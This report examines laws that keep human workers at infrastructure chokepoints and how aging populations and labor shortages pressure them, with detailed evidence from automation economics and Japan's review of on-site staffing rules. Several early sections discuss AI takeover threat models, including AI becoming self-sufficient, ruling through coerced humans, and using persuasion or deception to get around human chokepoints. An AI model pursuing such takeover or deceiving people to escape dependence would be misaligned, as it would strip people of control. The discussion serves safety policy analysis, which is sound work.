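# Demographic Decline, Labor Shortages and Rules That Require Human Operators

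## What human-operation mandates are for, and why a shrinking workforce matters to them

A human-operation mandate is a law, regulation or binding contract that requires a person to perform or directly control a task that a machine might do. For example, aviation rules require two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet, although the autopilot flies most of the route. New Jersey law forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline, so filling stations there employ attendants for a job that customers and card readers do elsewhere.

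A human chokepoint is a narrower case: a physical task that an industrial system cannot do without and that people deliberately keep in human hands. Pumping gas in New Jersey is not a chokepoint, because the pumps would work just as well without attendants. Repairing power lines could become one if a legislature reserved the job for people. A line broken in a storm stays dead until someone climbs up and mends it, so under such a law no software could restore the power without the line crews' cooperation.

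Governments and unions created the existing mandates to protect passengers, jobs or national security. Some people who worry about an AI takeover now see another use for them. But mandates require workers, and several of the countries with the most infrastructure to staff are running short of working-age people.

### The safety argument

AI systems need chips and electricity, and people mine the raw materials, make the chips, run the power plants and repair whatever breaks. An AI system that killed or disabled those people would soon lose its power supply. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety research, likewise argues that an AI that turns on the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. As long as AI depends on people in this way, they have a check on it, whatever its goals are. Robots that could do this work would remove that check, though a law that reserved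 certain tasks for humans might preserve it.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turned this reasoning into a bargaining model. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. A parameter θ measures the AI's independence: at θ = 0 it produces nothing without human help, and at θ = 1 it produces as much alone as it does with people. An AI that cares nothing for humans will give up at most a share of 1 − θ for their help, because that is what the help is worth to it. If x is the share that people need to live as well as they did before AI, and that share is also enough to keep human labor and institutions running, then a bargain that leaves both sides better off exists only if θ is below 1 − x. For example, if people need 30 percent of the resources, a deal is possible at θ = 0.6, where their help is worth 40 percent, but not at θ = 0.8, where it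 is worth 20 percent.

The AI's raw capability does not appear in that condition because it multiplies what the AI gets from cooperating and from acting alone by the same factor. This makes mandates appealing, since a human chokepoint is, in the model's terms, an attempt to hold θ down by law while capability keeps rising. Mohseni does not propose such laws, but more modestly recommends monitoring how much of the labor, chips and power that AI systems use still requires humans.

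In the same model, however, being needed does not guarantee being well treated. An AI with enough bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working, which may be less than they had before. Competition also removes people's leverage, because if the AI can buy the same input from several identical groups, they bid each other down until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A country that kept human operators in its power plants would therefore gain little if AI developers could build beside automated plants abroad. A mandate would also have to be in place and working long before anyone needed it, because a law needs an enforcer. Mohseni points out that once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer is either another AI or some constraint inside the AI itself.

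Human workers are also a check on other humans. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that workers and unions lose leverage once employers can use AI instead. A mandate would slow that loss in the jobs it covered, which helps explain why the safety and union arguments often lead to similar rules.

### Self-sufficient AI, and when it might arrive

How urgent this is depends on when AI could do without people. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone for this called self-sufficient AI. She defines it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of the AIs indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The machines would have to mine quartz, etch wafers, construct buildings and find new materials as the old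 ones ran out.

The definition depends on deployment as well as ability. Cotra gives the example of an AI that could run power plants while humans still build and maintain them. If everyone died, that AI might struggle to build robots fast enough to save the grid. A mandated human chokepoint is meant to create this gap between what AI could do and what it is in a position to do. Cotra doubts that the gap would last by itself. She expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay automation within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years after the abilities exist.

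In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and has said it might come within five. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

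They disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that it is mostly their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee points to hands, batteries and above all repair, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a human body that works for 30 years. He expects firms to use cheap specialized machines for 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest. He also doubts that all the necessary knowledge is written down. If every semiconductor worker vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that know-how because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the remainder by trial and error. She also leaves open the possibility that very capable AI will need few robots because it invents small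 self-replicating machines.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* found that robot output doubles about every three years on average across all types, or grows roughly tenfold in a decade. It estimated that the supply of precision gears caps humanoid robot production at about 500,000 a year, some 30 times the current output of around 17,000. Ten years of growth at the average rate would raise output to about 170,000 a year, while doubling every year would raise it to about 17 million. Lee talks of needing 100 million robots or a billion, and Cotra of millions of bodies. On the present trend, robot production is growing too slowly to meet Cotra's forecast unless AI itself speeds things up, as she expects. AI progress since 2025 supports her forecast more than robot production does.

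If Cotra's forecast is right, governments have perhaps a decade to write rules strong enough to withstand pressure from an industry that wants to move quickly. If Lee's is right, ordinary economics will keep people at the chokepoints for a long time without any law. The mandates would then begin to bind around the middle of the century or later, when the workforces of East Asia and much of Europe will be far smaller.

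### Control without self-sufficiency

A mandate could keep AI dependent on people without keeping people in charge, since rulers have often depended on the labor of people who had no say. Cotra herself says it is plausible that AI systems could take and firmly hold control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, and thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace them.

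Cotra and Lee both suppose that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, too many to coerce quietly. Cotra worries about that number falling to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of willing or frightened workers would then be enough to keep it running. A chokepoint staffed by a few specialists is therefore a weaker check than one spread over many workers in many places, though it costs much less.

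The American research organization RAND divided the problem similarly in a study of extinction risk. According to The Sociable's summary, an AI would need to aim to cause extinction, have access to key physical systems, be able to survive without human maintainers, and be able to persuade or deceive people. Chokepoints could obstruct an AI's access to those systems and its survival without maintainers, but they do not protect against persuasion, which is the obvious way around them.

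### Who has proposed such mandates

There are few proposals, and most lack detail. CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* (2025) comes closest to the full idea. It suggests banning AI from controlling power generation, gas lines and water treatment, so that a rogue system could not reach them. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, suggested banning humanoid robots, partly to ensure that computers still need people to maintain them. Coefficient Giving lists strengthening AI's reliance on humans among its open research questions but does not propose a design.

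In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) call for human monitoring at crucial points in every hazardous operation. They also raise the possibility of banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, where the benefits cannot justify the risk. They note that after a large attack by hijacked robots, people trained to repair the damage might be scarce because robots had taken over their work. But they warn that almost any restriction on what robots can do would reduce competitiveness, and they expect compliance to be hard to verify.

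Other proposals aim at the same danger and require few workers or none. In *Sovereignty by Design*, Hiroshi Okamoto, chief technology officer of the grid company TEPCO Power Grid, argues that people should keep legal and physical authority over AI's electricity supply, with hardware that the AI cannot reprogram. In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the leading AI companies to maintain the technical means to throttle or shut off their most powerful systems. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, countries cap the growth of their robot numbers. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes a cap of 80 million robots for the United States in 2032 and a price of about $200,000 for each permit. A cap would still run into the labor shortage, because employers would have to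 find workers for the jobs that the missing robots would have done.

No country appears to have a law whose purpose is to keep AI dependent on people. The closest laws and bills concern oversight. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas, water and road traffic. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and distinguishes systems that act unless a supervisor intervenes from systems that cannot act until a person approves. Only the second kind stops when the person leaves, so only that kind could keep AI dependent on people. Human approval isn't feasible for some power grid actions, which must happen within milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond.

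American states have taken different approaches to human control of AI in infrastructure. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 833 would have required a person to monitor AI in state-run infrastructure in real time and approve its actions, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. That bill stalled, and he has since introduced California Legislature's *SB 1011* (2026), whose title includes the words "Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection." E&E News' *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* describes provisions in the new bill to keep workers in control of power infrastructure and notify them before AI is introduced. Montana has a law in force, but it requires operators of AI-controlled infrastructure only to have a risk management policy, according to the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system*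 (2025). MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed a requirement to be able to return the infrastructure to human control.

Unions are the most consistent supporters of these rules. SSRC's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of American bills that keep a human in the loop, reports that labor advocates see them as a vital protection against job loss. That support helps the rules when jobs are scarce, but in a labor shortage fewer people need the protection, and employers' complaints that nobody applies become harder to dismiss.

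### The shrinking workforce

Demographic decline here means a lasting fall in the working-age population. The figures below approximate the medium projection for people aged 15 to 64 in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. They could be off by a few percent but are accurate enough to compare countries.

| Country | Around 2025 (millions) | 2050 (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
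| Japan | 73 | 54 | −26% |
| South Korea | 36 | 24 | −33% |
| China | 985 | 745 | −24% |
| Germany | 53 | 44 | −17% |
| Italy | 37 | 27 | −27% |
| Poland | 25 | 19 | −24% |
| United States | 223 | 232 | +4% |
| India | 1,000 | 1,130 | +13% |

National forecasters mostly agree. Japan's population institute expects about 55 million working-age people in 2050, and Statistics Korea expects about 24 million. Italy's statistics office is more optimistic, at close to 30 million. Most of the people who will be of working age in 2050 are already alive, so the figures for Japan, South Korea and China are fairly certain. Migration makes the figures for Germany, Poland and the United States less certain.

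The number of workers can rise for a time even as the working-age population shrinks. Japan's working-age population has fallen since the mid-1990s, yet more people had jobs there in 2024 than ever before, because more women and older people took up work. But the number of people who can still join the workforce this way is limited, and they do little to fill jobs that demand night shifts, heavy lifting or years of training.

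Discussions of Japan often cite a shortfall of 11 million workers by 2040. Hitachi's chief executive, Toshiaki Tokunaga, used the number in September 2026, according to News On Japan's *Hitachi Turns to AI to Ease Labor Shortages*. It comes from *Future Predictions 2040*, published in 2023 by the Recruit Works Institute, the research arm of a Japanese staffing company. The institute projected labor supply and demand separately. Projected supply fell as the population aged while projected demand stayed roughly level, leaving a gap of about 3.4 million workers in 2030 and 11 million in 2040. Actual vacancies in 2040 should be fewer, because long before then wages would rise, some services would close and employers would buy machines.

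At the event where Tokunaga spoke, Hitachi showed robots that do delicate wiring work and a virtual copy of a nuclear plant that lets staff check conditions without visiting. The company hopes to combine the virtual plant with inspection robots. A legislator concerned about safety might want to reserve such tasks for people, but the labor shortage is the reason given for automating them.

### Decline and shortage are different things

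A labor shortage exists when there are more vacancies than qualified applicants at the pay and conditions on offer. Demographic decline can cause one, but so can low wages, years of required training, or a license few people hold. Decline cannot explain the shortage at American chip factories, for example, because the American working-age population is growing. In *Asterisk*, interviewer Clara Collier observed that plans to bring chip production back to the United States run into a lack of trained people, and Lee added that Taiwanese workers may be more willing to take the night shift.

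The cause of a shortage affects which remedy makes sense. If bad pay or slow training caused it, higher pay or a shorter course can end it without changing the mandate. In a shrinking workforce, the same remedies still fill the post, but they tend to fill it with someone who was also needed in a hospital, a building firm or another mandated post. Employers who want to repeal a mandate have an interest in blaming demography for a shortage that better wages would end. Demography is sometimes the real cause, and establishing that requires evidence on pay, training and vacancies in the occupation concerned.

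Every case therefore raises the questions of what the mandate costs when workers are scarce and whether the state keeps it. The cost includes the wages of the people the mandate requires, the work they would otherwise have done, and the flights, trains or deliveries lost when a post stays empty. The second question is about credibility, which is how far others can expect a government to keep and enforce a rule once it becomes expensive. Economists have long studied this problem in the promises governments make and later break. A government can lose credibility by formally repealing a mandate, but also when a ministry grants exemptions, redefines what counts as being present, or stops sending inspectors. Credibility matters as much as cost to the safety argument, because a company or an AI that expects a mandate to lapse within a few years can prepare for that.

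## Does a shortage of workers cause automation? The economic evidence

Employers who cannot find workers can buy machines, and an employer with a suitable machine has a reason to oppose any rule that keeps a person in the job. Economists have good evidence that shortages lead to automation, at least in factories and on farms, but know much less about whether employers with suitable machines then oppose such rules. Employers can also respond to a shortage by raising pay, recruiting people who were not working, or producing less.

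### Aging and robots across countries

*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) gives the fullest account. In its model, people aged 21 to 55 do manual production work, which takes strength and dexterity, and people aged 56 and over do support work. Machines can do some of the production tasks, and a firm automates one of these tasks if the effective cost of a worker, W/A, is greater than the rental price of a machine, P. Here W is the wage and A is a worker's productivity relative to the machine.

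As the population ages, younger manual workers become scarcer relative to older workers. Their wages rise, and machines become cheaper than workers in more industries. Higher wages also make it more profitable to invent new machines, so machines become able to do more tasks. The model predicts that both effects will be strongest in industries that employ many younger manual workers and whose tasks are easy to automate. It does not predict whether aging makes a country poorer, because machines may make up for the missing workers.

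To test the model, the two economists compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured aging as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people over 56 to people aged 21 to 55. They included forecasts for the later years because a robot lasts about 12 years, so its buyer has to think ahead. The number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the half of the countries that aged faster, and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half.

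Acemoglu and Restrepo found that a rise of 10 percentage points in the aging ratio was associated with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, after controlling for income, population, schooling and the initial age structure. The average increase over the period was about 3 robots per thousand workers. Germany's aging ratio rose by some 20 points more than America's, enough to explain half of the two countries' difference in robot adoption.

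In a regression with no other variables, aging accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption between countries. This figure measures correlation, so it does not mean that aging caused 35 percent of robot adoption. The size of the effect depends on the method and is much less certain than its direction. The first draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), attributed only a quarter of the gap in robot adoption between Germany and the United States to aging, while a version of the published estimates that gives more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors attributes about 80 percent.

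Japan is missing from these regressions because in 2000 the robotics federation that supplies the data changed how it counted Japanese robots. Japan is included in the export and patent data, which show that aging countries also invent and sell more automation equipment.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, the use of robots is related to the ratio of older to younger workers. Once they account for that ratio, population growth or decline has no further relationship with robots. Low birth rates eventually make the workforce both older and smaller, so aging and shrinkage are easy to confuse. But the finding means that a projected fall in the working-age population is only a rough guide to how strongly employers will want machines.

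### Why aging looks like a cause

Causation could run the other way. If robots take over factory jobs, fewer young immigrants may come, leaving the country with an older population. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birth rates from 1950 to 1984 to predict how much each country would age, and related robot adoption to that prediction. Robots that firms bought 40 years later could not have affected birth rates in the 1960s. The estimates were slightly larger than before.

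Several other checks support the same conclusion. Aging between 1950 and 1990 does not predict robot adoption after 1993, although it might if companies in aging countries had a lasting preference for machinery. Aging countries imported more automatic welding machines and computer-controlled tools, but not more computers, tractors or vending machines. As the model predicts, the response was also larger in industries that rely heavily on younger workers. Ten points of additional aging led to about 0.25 more robots per thousand workers each year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which are among those industries, but only 0.05 in textiles. Some doubt remains because 60 countries is a small sample and birth rates may reflect other differences between them.

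The evidence from within the United States is weaker. There are no local counts of robots, so the economists checked which of 722 commuting zones (approximate local labor markets) had a robot integrator, a firm that installs and maintains robots. About 20 percent did. Ten points of additional aging raised the chance of having an integrator by about 6.5 percentage points when they predicted aging from past birth rates, but by only 1.5 points in a simple comparison. The gap may arise because young people move to towns where factories are hiring, which would hide the effect of aging. Still, the result depends heavily on the birth-rate method.

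### When the workers left: the Bracero program

Between 1942 and 1964 the Bracero program let Mexicans work on American farms for a season at a time. At its height it supplied almost half a million workers a year. The US government ended it on the last day of 1964 to raise pay and employment for American farm workers. Because only some states and crops had relied on the program, economists can compare them with the rest.

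*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, by Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), compares states that were more and less exposed to the loss of bracero labor. In the six most exposed, including California and Texas, braceros had made up about a third of seasonal farm workers. They calculated that losing that many workers should have raised wages by about 12 percent if growers could change nothing, or about 3 percent if growers could only buy more of the equipment they already used. Neither prediction fit the data. Wages rose no faster in the exposed states than elsewhere, and growers there did not hire more Americans.

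Growers' response depended on whether a machine existed for their crop. A tomato harvester that roughly doubled output per worker had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought it. California's growers adopted it rapidly as soon as the bracero program ended, while growers in Ohio, who had barely used braceros, did not. No comparable machine existed for asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery or pickling cucumbers. Production of all five fell sharply in the exposed states relative to the others, and stayed lower.

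The shortage also led to new inventions. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, counted American patents on harvesting equipment for 16 crops from 1948 to 1985. Foreign workers had supplied 55 percent of seasonal labor in lettuce but only 2 percent in tobacco. For each additional percentage point of foreign labor in a crop, patents rose by about 3.3 percent after the program ended. The effect reached its full size within three or four years and lasted at least 15. San suggests that some of the early inventions were already close to ready and needed only a small added incentive.

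The sample has only sixteen crops, but the result holds when San uses the distance from Mexico to where each crop grew to predict its reliance on braceros. The machines did not fully make up for the lost workers. Farm values fell in the counties that had relied most on braceros, relative to other counties in participating states.

### When workers arrived: ethnic Germans

The German evidence tests the same idea in the reverse case, an increase in workers. About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to Germany from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union between 1990 and 2006, and most took low-skilled work. At first they chose where to settle, often near factories. From 1996 most West German states assigned new arrivals to districts by quota, and those who left within three years lost their welfare benefits. The quotas depended mainly on population, area and tax revenue, so officials were not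 placing people according to employers' needs.

In *Labor supply and automation innovation*, Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024) used this policy to compare 127 regions. They found that a 10 percent increase in the low-skilled workforce lowered automation's share of a region's patents by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of about 27 percent. A typical region produced about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year, out of roughly 24. The number of other patents barely changed.

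The German policy's effect on automation peaked in the fourth year and then faded. It came mainly from large manufacturers and appeared only in regions where labor was already scarce. This suggests losing workers would spur automation most where employers are already struggling to hire. Demographic decline might have a longer-lasting effect because it removes workers year after year.

However, Danzer and colleagues cite research by Doran and Yoon, who found that mass immigration to the United States in the early twentieth century increased innovation overall. The findings may be compatible because, in theory, scarce labor encourages inventions that replace workers, while plentiful labor encourages inventions that make each worker more productive, since more people can use them.

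### Other ways to cope with scarcity

Japan and Germany have bought many robots, but far more of their people also have jobs than before. Employment in Japan rose by about five million between 2012 and 2024, to a record high. Over the same period, the share of working-age women with jobs rose from about 61 to 74 percent, and the number of workers aged 65 and over rose from about 6 million to more than 9 million. More than half of Japanese people aged 65 to 69 now work.

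In Germany, fewer than 40 percent of people aged 55 to 64 had jobs in 2000, compared with about 75 percent in 2024. Over that period, the government closed routes into early retirement and began raising the pension age from 65 to 67. Germany has more room than Japan to increase women's hours, since about half of employed German women work part-time.

Pay has risen less than the complaints about shortages would suggest. Japanese unions won average raises of just over 5 percent in 2024 and again in 2025, the largest in three decades. But average real wages fell every year from 2022 to 2024 because prices rose faster than pay. German real wages fell by about 4 percent in 2022 and had not quite recovered two years later. These averages may hide large raises in particular occupations, but they do not suggest that employers in general have raised pay as much as they can to fill jobs.

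Some employers respond to a shortage by doing less. Kongo Bus, a company near Osaka, closed all its routes in December 2023 because it could not find enough drivers. A weak economy can also end a shortage. In mid-2022 about half of German firms surveyed by the ifo Institute said a lack of skilled workers was holding them back. By early 2025 the share had fallen to little more than a quarter. The population had kept aging, but the economy had shrunk and firms needed fewer people.

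### From buying machines to repealing rules

The growers and manufacturers in these studies were free to automate, but a human-operation mandate takes that option away. In the terms of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, if a machine can do the task more cheaply, the mandate costs the employer the difference between W/A and P. If a worker costs $50 for a given amount of work and a machine costs $40, the mandate costs $10. If scarcity raises the wage by 20 percent, the worker costs $60 and the cost of the mandate doubles to $20. Before the machine becomes cheaper, the mandate costs nothing and employers have little reason to fight it, so a rule can survive for decades without controversy and then quickly become expensive.

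Higher costs give employers a reason to lobby, but a government may not give in. Ending the Bracero program restricted the supply of farm labor, and Congress did not revive it, although growers lost money and American farm workers gained no measurable benefit. The restriction probably lasted partly because tomato and cotton growers could turn to machines. A rule requiring human workers would have left them in the same position as lettuce growers, who had no machine to buy and grew less. A country can import lettuce, but it needs staffed control rooms to keep its power plants running. In essential services, employers would have to pay more or persuade the government to change the rule, so the political pressure would probably be greater than it was on farms.

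It is also unclear how far evidence about manual work applies to mandated jobs. Repairing power lines resembles the production work in the model, so it should become more expensive to staff as a country ages. Supervising equipment from a desk depends more on experience, and in the model aging lowers the wages of older workers, so it could even make these jobs easier to fill. There are few studies of service robots, and not all of them show robots replacing people. Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and kept them longer.

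AI could make desk work much easier to automate, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot data end in 2014, and they leave AI's effects to future research. AI could also ease the labor shortage by displacing workers. San argues that this would make labor more plentiful and weaken the incentive for further automation. Some displaced workers could retrain for jobs that rules require a human to do, though an accountant cannot quickly become a line repairer.

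A mandate also does not stop other countries from improving the machines it excludes. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that Germany and Japan made and exported over 80 percent of the robots installed worldwide in 2017. As aging countries develop better and cheaper machines, P falls everywhere, including in countries with plenty of workers. A mandate in the United States could therefore become more expensive because Japan is aging, even if American employers have no trouble hiring.

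## Japan's repeal of rules that require a person on site

In November 2021 the Japanese government set up a commission, headed by the prime minister, to find legal provisions written on the assumption that a person will look at something, go somewhere or stay there. Officials call them "analog regulations." An employer subject to one of these provisions could use a machine instead of a person only after a ministry changed the rule or confirmed that it already allowed the machine.

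In June 2022 the commission announced a review of about 10,000 provisions and planned to do most of the work over the next two years, according to a notice from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, *デジタル原則を踏まえた当課所管法令の適用に係る解釈の明確化等について* (2024). That December it set a timetable for the provisions in laws and ordinances, and in March 2023 it extended the review to notices and circulars, which often contain the practical detail. The government dissolved the commission later in 2023, and the Digital Agency, which runs Japan's digital policy at ministry level, has followed up on the work since.

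### What the government counted

The review covered seven categories of rule. The Digital Agency's *アナログ規制見直しの取組状況* (2025) gives the position at the end of September 2025:

| Category | Provisions found | Needing change | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by eye | 3,546 | 1,998 | 1,976 |
| Audits on the premises | 161 | 141 | 141 |
| Inspections at fixed intervals | 1,495 | 1,173 | 1,162 |
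| On-site staffing | 1,371 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Face-to-face training | 627 | 597 | 585 |
| Notices posted on paper | 1,119 | 865 | 780 |
| Viewing documents in person | 1,748 | 1,291 | 1,280 |

The agency also counted 2,095 provisions that named floppy disks or similar media, and 43 requests from business, for a total of 12,205 provisions. It judged that 8,162 needed to change, and ministries had changed 8,017 of those, or 98 percent. Officials often cite a total of 9,669, which leaves out the notices and circulars.

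By April 2026, Japan had changed 8,038 of the rules. The agency expected to have changed 99.7 percent by the end of May, once a new rule on posting public notices online took effect, according to the Digital Agency's *The Digital System Reform Review committee (10th Meeting)* (2026). It published its final follow-up on August 17, 2026, and in September it stopped updating its public tally, the *Review of analog regulations Status Dashboard*.

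These figures overstate how much Japan repealed, because a ministry can complete a review without changing the law. For example, one provision requires late-night bars and similar businesses to keep customers from causing a nuisance. The Digital Agency's *デジタル原則を踏まえたアナログ規制の見直しに係る工程表のフォローアップ* (2024), which goes through the provisions one by one, marks this one as finished because the police issued a circular allowing web cameras alongside patrols by staff. Some of the 351 on-site staffing provisions that needed no change already allowed technology, so not all of them are rules that Japan chose to keep.

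### From a person on site to a person on call

On-site staffing rules take two forms. Some require a qualified person to stay at an office or facility, which prevents them from working from home. Others let the person move about but forbid them to hold the same post anywhere else, so a company with ten sites needs ten qualified people. Officials described both forms at a March 2022 hearing, according to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *Digital Extraordinary Administrative Advisory Committee Working Group (7th)* (2022).

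The commission sorted such rules into three phases. In phase 1 the law requires the person on site. In phase 2 it still requires the person, but lets them use cameras and remote monitoring to work from elsewhere or look after several sites. In phase 3 technology does the job and the requirement is removed. The commission wanted ministries to move every rule up at least one phase where they could. Osawa, the official who presented the scheme, said that even in phase 3 companies would still have to appoint a qualified person, but one person could be responsible for many facilities.

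Osawa's first example of a rule that had already changed was the one requiring engineers to stay at thermal power plants and watch them continuously. An operator no longer needs them there if its monitoring is as good as continuous observation and the plant will shut down safely and reliably when something goes wrong. These conditions protect the plant and its neighbors but not the electricity supply, because a plant that has shut itself down may have to wait for someone to arrive and restart it. People can therefore still be needed to restart a plant after the law has stopped requiring them for normal running.

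Japan has also relaxed its rules for construction. The law requires a qualified engineer to work on only one building site if the contract exceeds a certain size. Since April 2025, an engineer has been able to cover more than one site if each contract is worth less than ¥100 million (¥200 million for general building work), the sites are within about two hours of each other, and equipment lets the engineer see them remotely. Shimotsuke City's summary for local contractors, *建設業法の一部改正による現場技術者等の専任要件の見直しについて*, adds that the company must name a contact person for each job, who need not stay at the site and in most trades needs no experience.

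Fumiaki Kobayashi, the senior vice-minister who chaired the 2022 hearing, opened it by telling the ministries that the industries they oversaw would face "an overwhelming shortage of labor in the future" and asking them to treat this as a shared problem. He also argued that many rules were out of date because the technology that could replace them had not existed when they were written.

### Chief electrical engineers

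Japan's electricity law requires the owner of any sizable electrical installation to appoint a chief engineer, who supervises its construction, maintenance and operation. The duty covers power plants and transmission lines, as well as factories, office buildings and convenience stores that receive power at high voltage. A third-class license is enough for most installations below 50,000 volts, a second-class license for those below 170,000 volts, and a first-class license for installations of any voltage.

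Japan began to loosen the rule in 1965, when its workforce was still growing. Officials feared that small businesses could not afford an engineer and would fail to appoint one, so they let those businesses hire an outside supervisor instead. METI's *電気保安人材を巡る対応状況について* (2026) describes how the ministry widened this exemption over the following decades. The ministry limits each supervisor's workload by assigning points to sites, which must total less than 33. A small site that only charges electric cars counts for 0.4 points, so one engineer can supervise up to 82 of them.

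The labor shortage became the ministry's main argument much later. In March 2023 an official told a working group that Japan might be short of 1,000 second-class and 800 third-class engineers by 2030. Outside supervisors already did more than 90 percent of the work, and more than half of those in the main professional bodies were over 50. The official had also heard of one region where owners could no longer find anyone to appoint. METI's *電気保安人材等に関する制度の合理化について* (2024) warned that the gap might widen rapidly as the population fell.

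Japan had no general shortage of licensed people, however. In an earlier forecast, METI found more than twice as many holders of third-class licenses as the country needed, but expected the firms that supervise on contract to run short from about 2020. Many license holders did other work or lacked the years of experience that the ministry required of outside supervisors. Some projections also included the effect of demography as an assumption. In a study for METI with projections to 2035, for example, the number of new licenses was assumed to rise and fall with the population of each age group.

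The ministry responded by making engineers easier to produce and by spreading each of them more thinly:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest solar plant that can use an outside supervisor | 2,000 kW | 5,000 kW (2021) |
| Experience an outside supervisor needs | 3 to 5 years | 2 years, with practical training (2024) |
| Who must be able to reach a jointly supervised site within two hours | The chief engineer | A technician (2022) |
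| Visits to an outsourced site | About once a month | Every three months, with remote monitoring (2025) |

The first of these changes predates the commission. METI's *電気事業法施行規則等の一部を改正する省令案等の概要* (2021) was published seven months before the commission was created, and it justified the change by the falling number of electrical safety staff.

The change to the two-hour rule matters most for human control. A chief engineer who supervised several sites used to have to live or work within two hours of each. Now the engineer can be anywhere, as long as a technician can reach the site within two hours. The technician does not need a chief engineer's license and may be a qualified electrician or a graduate of an approved course. In return, the company must monitor the equipment remotely, train the technician, protect its systems against cyberattack and plan for disasters. The chief engineer, who has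 the authority and the most training, now learns about the site through a network.

An engineer who wants to supervise seven or more sites faces closer scrutiny. METI's *主任技術者制度の解釈及び運用（２０２１０２０８保局第２号）の一部を改正する規程 新旧対照表* explains that an engineer with so many sites will often be unable to supervise them properly, though a wind farm run as a unit counts as one site. In January 2026 the ministry published the conditions it expects companies to meet. They must track the engineer's hours, maintain all the sites to the same standard and have enough staff to respond if an earthquake damages several at once.

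The changes seem to have worked for now. In their 2023 survey, the regional associations that do much of the contract supervision predicted that they would be about 500 people short by fiscal 2030, out of a workforce of 5,000 to 6,000. By March 2025 they no longer expected any shortage, according to METI's *電気保安人材を巡る現状及び今後の課題について* (2026). The ministry credits rule changes, recruitment campaigns and remote monitoring.

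Much of the improvement came from a larger supply of engineers. The ministry began holding the third-class exam twice a year in 2022, and from 2023 it let candidates take the exam on a computer on a day of their choice. The number of people earning the license each year more than doubled, even as the population of young adults kept shrinking. Too few exam dates had therefore caused at least part of the shortage that looked demographic. The ministry could have tried these changes first, without changing the inspection visits, although it is unclear whether that would have eliminated the whole shortage.

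Japan will find it harder to work around its population decline after 2030. It will have about 740,000 fifteen-year-olds in 2038, about 31 percent fewer than in 2023. Thirty-one schools and colleges gave up their approved courses for chief engineers between fiscal 2021 and 2024, and the number of solar plants that need supervision keeps growing.

The duty to appoint a chief engineer survived these changes. In its 2024 notice, METI maintained that the duty had never required anyone to stay in a particular place and that the regulations already allowed shared posts under certain conditions. The commission's review therefore clarified the rule without repealing it, and METI loosened it through its own amendments.

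### What ministries and trade bodies defended

Ministries most often objected that nobody had shown the technology to be good enough. They accepted changes to about 8,600 of the 9,669 provisions without technical tests. For the other 1,043, mostly safety rules, they first wanted evidence that a machine could match a person, according to the Digital Agency's *Technology-based Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform (Part 3)* (2025). The agency arranged tests for 457 of these provisions and left the other 586 to the ministries. It spent about ¥4.5 billion on 32 trial projects.

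Some of the technologies failed, and the agency marked them as unsuitable in its public guide. But the ministries had demanded proof partly to gain time. They never ran tests for nearly 38 percent of the 586 provisions they had kept for themselves. When the agency asked why, they said that the technologies involved, such as video calls, plainly worked.

METI kept one group of rules, those requiring periodic inspections of electrical equipment, after a study it commissioned found no technology that would justify abolishing the inspections. Companies may use digital tools during an inspection, but they still have to carry it out.

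At the 2022 hearing, the health ministry's representative, Sasago, was willing to let managers of care services do administrative work from home. But for anything that affected elderly clients directly, the ministry wanted trials and the advice of its social security council, which by law must comment on changes to the standards. Sasago pointed out that care managers also notice loose handrails and family trouble on their monthly visits, and that many home helpers are themselves elderly and find new devices a burden.

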